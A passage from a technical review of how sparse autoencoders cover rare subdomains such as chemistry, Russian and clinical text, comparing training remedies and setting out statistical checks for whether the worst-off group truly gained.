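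Adding new latents to the general SAE worked nearly as well as the residual SAE, and slightly better on chemistry and Russian, but it activated more latents. On Russian text it used 71 per token, compared with 62 for the residual SAE. On UN debates, allowing the residual SAE ten latents per token raised its explained variance to 0.781 at an L0 of 66, slightly above the 0.774 that adding new latents achieved at an L0 of 64. The two methods perform similarly enough that the choice between them may depend on convenience.

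The improvement is larger where the general SAE performed worse. Explained variance on Russian text rose by 0.27 on Qwen but only 0.06 on Llama 3.1 8B, where a publicly available SAE already explained 0.657 of the variance. In six further languages on Qwen, the residual SAE brought explained variance to between 0.695 and 0.748, from as low as 0.348 for Japanese.

In automated tests, the chemistry latents were somewhat easier to explain than general ones. A model that used a written explanation to predict whether a latent fires scored an average of 0.75 for latents from the residual SAE and 0.67 for a sample from the general SAE. But the residual SAE was tested on chemistry text and the general SAE on web text, which may explain part of the difference.

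### When extra latents interfere

Freezing the general SAE doesn't guarantee that general text will be safe, because the new latents may fire there too. Suppose one fires with activation $a$, its atom $d$ has length one, and the general SAE has left an error $e$. The squared error then changes by

$$\|e-a\,d\|^2-\|e\|^2=a^2-2a\,(d\cdot e).$$

This is negative only if $d\cdot e>a/2$. For example, if $a=0.5$ and $d\cdot e=0.1$, the error rises by 0.15. The latent is harmless on general text only if it is inactive or happens to point towards what the reconstruction is missing.

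Training a residual SAE on the domain alone doesn't directly penalise its latents for firing elsewhere. Koriagin and colleagues found that training on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. They report little interference after 200 million tokens, although one of their captions puts the threshold at 50 million. Either threshold is a problem for a very rare subdomain. The physics search described above returned only 13.9 million tokens, and Russian and chemistry are large fields by comparison. Adding some general text to the training data could help by penalising the residual SAE for firing there unnecessarily.

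Several residual SAEs can also interfere with one another, since each learns to correct the same original error. If two predicted $e$ exactly, their sum would be $2e$, and the remaining error would be as large as if neither had been added. The overlap was small for three very different domains. With all three residual SAEs active, explained variance was 0.711 on chemistry, 0.714 on Russian and 0.770 on UN debates, while on general text it fell from about 0.72 to between 0.712 and 0.715. Neighbouring subdomains, such as organic and inorganic chemistry, would probably overlap more.

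### Dictionaries for a single domain

If users care about only one field, they can train an SAE on that field from the start. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, using Google's Gemma 2 models and about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At every L0, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than those in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad data. The medical SAEs' latents responded to subjects such as infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas the GemmaScope examples included latents for "often" and "overall".

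The match between training and test data probably explains some of this advantage. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example in the same format. An SAE trained on such text can learn the phrasing of exam questions as well as medicine, much as the physics SAE overfitted to its seed. Testing on clinical notes or textbooks would help separate the effect of learning medicine from that of learning exam phrasing.

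O'Neill and colleagues also used a linear map to predict the SAEs' errors from the activations. The map predicted the medical SAEs' errors less well, which they take as a sign that these SAEs miss fewer linear features. But errors should be harder to predict for any SAE that reconstructs more of the input, as the medical SAEs do. At the other extreme, an SAE that returned zero for every input would have an error equal to the input, which a linear map could predict perfectly. Lower predictability is therefore only weak evidence about which features are missing.

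### Combining several general dictionaries

All the methods so far require someone to name the subdomain. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) instead combines several SAEs trained on the same general text. In naive bagging, the SAEs start from different random weights and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones, and the ensemble adds up their outputs. Boosting resembles Koriagin and colleagues' method but uses the same general data at every stage.

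Bagging helps a rare concept only if at least one SAE learns it. If each of eight SAEs has an independent 10% chance of learning the concept, there is a 57% chance that at least one does. But averaging divides that SAE's contribution by eight, so the new latent may be useful for monitoring but hardly improve reconstruction. The SAEs are also all trained to minimize the same average loss, so a concept too rare to get a latent in one will probably be missing from all eight.

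Boosting has a better chance of covering a rare group. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the data and has an error of 0.90, while the common group's error is 0.20. The rare group then contributes about 4% of the total error. If later SAEs reduce the common group's error to 0.02 before they help the rare group, that share rises to 31%, which makes average-loss training more likely to use its next atom for the rare group.

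Gadgil and colleagues compared ensembles of eight SAEs with one larger SAE that had the same total number of latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the larger SAE explained 94.8% of the variance, bagging 97.4% and boosting 99.5%. The ensembles' atoms were also more consistent between training runs. These figures are for general text, so they don't show whether the ensembles also did better on rare subdomains.

The benefits were smaller on downstream tasks. Gadgil and colleagues repeated the task of telling professors from nurses, removing the 20 latents most associated with gender from an SAE on one layer of Pythia 70M. On a scale where 0 is the biased classifier and 1 is a classifier trained on balanced data, the larger SAE scored 0.047, bagging 0.021 and boosting 0.066. Muhamed and colleagues' general SAEs would score about 0.86 on this scale before retraining. They edited every layer and chose the best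 number of latents, so the editing procedure seems to matter far more than the choice between these dictionaries.

### Oversampling a topic

A more direct approach is to add text about the subdomain to the ordinary training mix. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes one such experiment. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the closest ones responded to dangerous or illegal items in general. The researchers generated synthetic text on the topic and included it when training an SAE. In this SAE, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts responded specifically to text about modifying pathogens.

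Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result and gives no figures for the number of new latents, the amount of synthetic text or the effect on other topics. The result still suggests that Claude already represented the distinctions and the SAE had missed them, since only the SAE's training data had changed.

The relation Templeton and colleagues observed between concept frequency and dictionary size suggests how much extra text might be needed. With the 12 million live latents of that SAE, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have to become about 80 times as common to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. Even 10,000 such concepts would then make up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. But this relation describes concepts at their natural frequencies, and no one has shown that it holds when researchers change those frequencies.

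Oversampling also sets group weights by hand, and like a weighted loss, it leaves fewer atoms for other text. But new text adds variety, whereas a larger weight on a few old passages encourages memorisation. Synthetic text adds less variety if the passages resemble one another. The SAE may then use its new atoms to represent the style of the model that generated the text, which is a reason to test the latents on real documents.

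### Masked training for unfamiliar text

An SAE may also fail on text unlike its training data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace a random 30% of the tokens in each training passage with "..." before running the language model, then train the SAE to reconstruct the resulting activations. They do this to break up words that usually occur together, because such pairs make specific latents more likely to absorb general ones.

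The SAEs had 4,096 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score, which is higher when there is less absorption, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance fell by 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. On Gemma, masking made the absorption score slightly worse at an L0 of 80 or 160, so the benefit seems to be limited to sparser codes.

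The researchers also trained probes on the codes and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data. Masking improved the average AUROC by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still scored higher.

Masking could make rare subdomains harder to learn. Tokenisers often split technical terms into several pieces, and a five-token term stays intact only $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time, so masking would make intact copies of it about six times rarer. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't measure coverage by frequency, so it is unclear whether better generalisation makes up for this. If labels are available, leaving the rare subdomain's text unmasked would avoid the problem.

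### Cost, labels and harm to other text

The experiments differ too much in models and data to rank the remedies by accuracy, but they do show what each one requires.

| Remedy | What users must supply | Training in the experiments | Effect on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retrieved text | A small seed | About 4 million tokens | Probably harmful, more so with longer training |
| Residual SAE | A large domain corpus | 1 billion tokens | Less than 1% change after full training |
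| Dictionary for one domain | A domain corpus | 49 million tokens | Needs a separate SAE for other text |
| Ensemble of eight | Nothing | Eight runs of 800 million tokens | Better reconstruction, more active latents |
| Oversampling | Real or synthetic text on the topic | A training run on the new mix | Fewer atoms, by an unknown amount |
| Masked training | Nothing | 500 million tokens | Slightly worse reconstruction at low L0 |

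Retrieval and fine-tuning seem the best first choice for studying a known collection of documents. They take little compute, and users can keep the original SAE for everything else. Monitoring is harder, because a specialised SAE has to process mostly ordinary text. If a topic accounts for one token in ten million and its latent fires wrongly on one ordinary token in 100,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case. A residual SAE or oversampling is safer for monitoring if training includes enough ordinary text.

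The residual approach is less attractive with many subdomains. Twenty groups would require 20 additional SAEs, and the small losses on general text could add up. Group DRO would need only one dictionary, but the groups would have to share its atoms and every training example would need a group label. An intermediate approach would be to measure every group's regret on a small labelled set, train a residual SAE only for the group with the highest regret, and then measure again. This would direct extra latents to the worst-off group while still minimizing average loss at each stage.

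## Testing whether the worst-off group gained

An SAE can have a lower error on the worst-off group without having better atoms for it. It may use more active latents on that group's text, it may have memorised the group's training passages, or one training run may have gone well by chance. Five checks help rule out these explanations, starting with the easiest to run.

### Five checks

Researchers should first measure each group's error separately, on documents outside the training data. Two passages from one document often share names and phrasing, so each document must go entirely into either the training set or the held-out set. Comparing several settings requires two held-out sets, one for choosing the setting and one for the final result. For example, in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) tried seven weights for a new loss term in short runs, picked one by a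 rule set in advance, then trained three pairs of SAEs for longer and scored them on fresh text.

The dictionaries should also have the same number of latents and the same L0 on each group. Matching the overall L0 is not enough, because two SAEs can both average 50 active latents while one uses 50 on clinical notes and the other uses 70. If a group's L0 differs between methods, researchers can train each method at several sparsity levels and compare errors where that L0 is equal. Deshpande's main SAEs used BatchTopK, but a smaller comparison with TopK showed about the same gain, so the gain probably didn't come from a shift of active latents between tokens.

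The third check is to repeat the training with several random seeds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On nine of the measures, a different variant was best for each seed. Training the two methods in pairs that share starting weights and data order helps. Even then, if the methods were equally good, the new one would win three out of three pairs one time in eight, and five out of five one time in 32.

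Seeds matter even more for individual latents. Chanin cites work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the same SAE from a different seed, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A rare topic may therefore have its own latent in one run but not in the next, so reporting the share of runs in which such a latent appears is more informative than showing one example.

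A fourth check compares group DRO with an SAE trained on average loss, with every group sampled equally often. Equal sampling is simpler and achieved much of the gain in Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments. Another baseline trains a new SAE with the group weights fixed at their averages from the group DRO run. If this SAE does as well, the gain came from the data mix rather than from changing the weights during training. Every run should process the same number of tokens and have the same limit on repeated passages.

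Finally, researchers can exclude one group from training, along with any related text they find in the general corpus. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover an excluded group. If patents are excluded and their error is lower under group DRO than under average-loss training, the atoms learned for law and chemistry probably help with patents too. If their error is higher, group DRO may have improved the listed groups by making unlisted text worse. The test is worth repeating with two or three groups, because a single one could give a misleading answer.

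### The bias of a maximum

The chance errors that can mislead group DRO when there are many small groups also bias the test of its results. Suppose that 20 groups have the same true error $L$, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g \hat L_g\Big]\approx L+1.87\,\sigma.$$

With a standard error of 0.02, the largest estimate is about 0.037 too high on average.

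This bias doesn't cancel when we compare two methods. Suppose average-loss training leaves one group at a true error of 0.33 and the other 19 at 0.20. The worst group almost always has the largest estimate, so the largest estimate averages 0.33. Group DRO brings all 20 groups to 0.30, but the largest of the 20 estimates averages 0.337. Group DRO therefore looks slightly worse, although it has lowered the true worst-group error by 0.03. The bias is largest when the groups' true errors are nearly equal, and group DRO tends to equalize them.

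We can fix this by choosing the worst group on one sample and scoring it on another. The chance errors that led to the choice don't affect the second sample, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's error. Splitting the existing data in half raises each estimate's standard error from 0.02 to 0.028. We can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the results.

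The chosen group may not be the true worst one, so this method can err slightly in the other direction, underestimating the worst group's error. If two groups have true errors of 0.30 and 0.28, each estimated with a standard error of 0.028, the wrong group has the higher error in the first sample about 31% of the time, and the average score is 0.294 instead of 0.30. Publishing every group's error and standard error as well is therefore sensible. The standard errors should be computed by resampling whole documents, since tokens in the same document are not independent.

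### Equal error, different information

Even an accurate estimate of reconstruction error doesn't determine which information the SAE has kept. Suppose one coordinate of the activations records a document's formatting, with variance 0.9, and another records which of two drugs the document discusses, with variance 0.1. An SAE that erases the drug coordinate and reproduces the formatting exactly has an error of 0.1, as does one that reproduces the drug coordinate exactly and makes an error of 0.1 on the formatting. A probe for the drug would work only on the second SAE's reconstruction.

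Deshpande makes this precise with ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations and $y$ is a list of labels, the best probe's predictions are $K_Xy$, where

$$K_X=X(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

A new probe trained on the reconstructions $\hat X$ with labels $y$ predicts $K_{\hat X}y$. The readout distortion for $y$ is $\|K_Xy-K_{\hat X}y\|_2^2$. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 while each preserves some labels better than the other.

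The two measures also penalize a missing direction differently. For a model limited only in its number of directions, leaving out a direction with variance $v$ adds $v$ to the squared error, but $\big(v/(v+\lambda)\big)^2$ to the readout distortion averaged over all possible labels. At $\lambda=0.01$, the readout penalties are 0.98 for the formatting coordinate and 0.83 for the drug coordinate, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 in squared error. Formatting has the larger penalty under both measures, so a model that can keep only one direction keeps formatting either way. To change the order, users have to give extra weight to the labels they care about.

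On GPT-2 small, adding the unweighted distortion to the loss reduced distortion on held-out text by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, with slightly lower reconstruction error. The gain was uneven, since the new SAE was clearly better on 67% to 69% of random label directions but the ordinary one was clearly better on 9% to 10%. In a synthetic experiment, Deshpande gave extra weight to a chosen set of weak features, which is closer to protecting a rare subdomain. This lowered the distortion for those features by 25% without visibly worsening reconstruction. Nobody seems to have tried the weighted version on the distinctions within a real rare subdomain.

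In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many features an SAE can miss despite good reconstruction. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with widely varying frequencies, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so reconstruction error did not show how badly the SAEs had missed the rare ones.

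### Perplexity with the reconstructions spliced in

Replacing a network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions tests whether the network can use them. O'Neill and colleagues report "loss recovered", a scale on which an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a mediocre SAE can score close to 100%. If the network's loss is 2.5 normally, 12.5 with zeros and 2.8 with reconstructions, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss, but perplexity is 35% higher than normal.

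Like average reconstruction error, perplexity can hide specific failures. If knowing the drug matters for one token in 50 of a clinical note, and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.02. With reconstructions from Deshpande's new SAEs, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were 1% to 3% closer to the original by KL divergence than with those from ordinary SAEs, but its accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. A test for a rare group should therefore include prompts whose answers depend on the distinctions that matter in that group.

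### Token coverage and explanation scores

Logit-lens coverage is the number of tokens that at least one atom strongly promotes. It depends only on the atoms, so it can't show whether the encoder activates a latent at the right time. Meaningless atoms may also cover many tokens. The top-ten lists of Muhamed and colleagues' Gemma SAEs have 163,840 places. If random atoms filled these places with tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 256,000, they would cover 47% of it. Real output matrices favour some tokens, so the true figure is probably lower, but researchers can easily compute it and compare it with the coverage of trained atoms.

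Explanation scores measure how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. They cover only the latents that exist, so an SAE with no latents for clinical text can still score highly. The usual average also counts every latent equally. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a dictionary could score well by having many latents for specific word pairs and a few uninterpretable ones that do most of the reconstruction. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires. For a rare subdomain, the firing rates should come from that subdomain's text, because rates from general text would give almost no weight to its specialised latents.

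In a 2024 update, Anthropic describes a test that starts from a list of concepts instead. For each concept, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves the concept. The test then picks a latent that fires on only one of the sentences, and Claude uses other text that activates the latent to predict which one. The researchers designed this test because a latent that seemed to represent flowers might fire on a description of one flower but not another. One could adapt it to a rare subdomain by listing the subdomain's concepts and counting the sentence pairs that no latent distinguishes. The researchers warn that their tests probably can't resolve small differences between SAE designs.

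Korznikov and colleagues suggest comparing any score with that of a partly random SAE. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked at least as well for editing facts through their latents. This restriction is fairly loose, since an atom can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it learns. With completely fixed random atoms, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, but probes on the single best latent could still match those on a fully trained SAE. A group's gain is more convincing if a partly random SAE of the same size doesn't have the same gain.

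### Probes and familiar test data

Probes come closest to measuring whether a distinction is usable, but the result depends on the kind of probe and on the test data. Deshpande's readout gain came from probes that used the whole reconstruction. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia 160M, probes limited to five latents scored 0.004 lower in AUROC with the new loss. The gain therefore may not help someone who monitors individual latents.

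Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their out-of-distribution test used prompts from other datasets and jailbreaks (phrasings that try to get around a model's safeguards) that did not appear in training. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on these new prompts. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was for probes on the SAE's reconstructions.

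| SAE | Deficit on familiar kinds of prompt | Deficit on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| General SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the SAEs seem to have lost nothing important, and the deficit appears only on new ones. Probes on about 20 latents were also near-perfect on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. For clinical notes, the equivalent test would use notes from a hospital that supplied no training data.

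These results concern a single task, and "harmful intent" may not correspond to any simple combination of features. The SAEs also helped the researchers train the raw-activation probes. SAE latents showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the researchers removed this and other misleading cues before training the final probes. But the raw-activation probes show that the reconstructions lost some of the information available in the activations.

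Chanin measured how much the standard scores vary by chance. The figures below come from evaluating one SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single evaluations that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the best latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probe on the best latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
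| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds don't account for variation between training runs. A score for one rare group would also be based on fewer tasks, so it would usually be noisier.

A more basic problem is that SCR and TPP may not reliably track SAE quality. SCR measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, as in the Bias in Bios experiments, and TPP measures whether removing a concept's latents damages only the probe for that concept. On synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. TPP scores fell during training when the test removed 50 or more latents. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that masked training raised SCR on Pythia from 8.4 to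 20.2 at an L0 of 160, but Chanin's results make it hard to know whether the SAE improved.

The probes on 113 datasets were the most reliable measure Chanin tested. By this measure, Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND also did well on Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over several training runs, its best single latents reached an accuracy of 0.789 with 524,288 latents, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The difference is well above Chanin's threshold. But these figures are also averages over the 113 tasks, so they don't separate common concepts from rare ones.

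All of these measures are substitutes for the user's actual task. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* makes this point about reconstruction error and the network's loss, and suggests that improving them means little until performance on a useful task improves too. The final test for the worst-off group should therefore be performance on that group's own task, such as finding every note that mentions a drug interaction, with a probe on raw activations as the baseline.

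### Choosing between three dictionaries

In this invented example, a corpus is 95% general text, 4% law and 1% clinical notes. If a dictionary of the original size had to cover only one group, the lowest error it could reach would be 0.10 on general text, 0.12 on law and 0.25 on clinical notes. A research team trains three SAEs and measures the errors below on held-out text. Regret is a group's error minus its lowest achievable error.

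| Training | General | Law | Clinical | Average error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.127 | 0.20 (clinical) |
| Group DRO on regret | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.172 | 0.07 (all three) |
| Average loss with extra clinical latents | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.126 | 0.10 (law) |

The extra latents are the better choice for a user who mostly processes general text but needs to recognise clinical content, because they remove most of the clinical regret without raising the error on general text or law. Average-loss training alone makes sense only if clinical text doesn't matter to the user, or if the team can't collect enough of it to train the extra latents.

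Group DRO suits a user who doesn't know the future mix of text and wants the strongest guarantee. Whatever the mix, its error is at most 0.07 above the best that a single dictionary of the original size could reach, compared with 0.10 for the extra latents. But a better guarantee doesn't mean a lower error on most mixes. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the shares of general, legal and clinical text, group DRO's error minus that of the extra latents is

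$$0.05a-0.03b-0.01c.$$

If the mix contains only general and legal text, group DRO has the lower error when legal text makes up more than 62.5% of it. If the mix contains only general and clinical text, clinical notes would have to make up more than 83% of it.

If the dictionary can't grow, the choice is between average loss and group DRO. When clinical notes make up more than 28% of a mix of general and clinical text, group DRO has the lower error. It could suit a hospital that uses one SAE for both clinical notes and ordinary correspondence. A hospital that analyses only clinical notes would do better with a dictionary for that domain, which could approach an error of 0.25.

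The clinical latents don't help a law firm. Group DRO lowers the error on legal text from 0.22 to 0.19, but adding legal latents might do the same without raising the error on general text. If the legal latents lowered the error on legal text to 0.18, a dictionary with both the clinical and legal latents would have an average error of about 0.125 and a worst regret of 0.08, now on clinical notes.

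The comparison also fails the equal-size check, because the third dictionary has more latents. The team should retrain the other two methods with the same number of extra latents before concluding that targeted latents are better. The regrets should also be recomputed for the larger size. If a dictionary of that size could reach 0.23 on clinical notes alone, the third dictionary's clinical regret would be 0.10 instead of 0.08, equal to its regret on law.

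The clinical errors of 0.32 and 0.33 are too close to tell apart if each has a standard error of 0.02, but the fall from 0.45 is clear. A user who cares mainly about clinical notes should choose between the last two dictionaries by testing which one's latents better distinguish the drugs and diagnoses of interest in notes from a new hospital.
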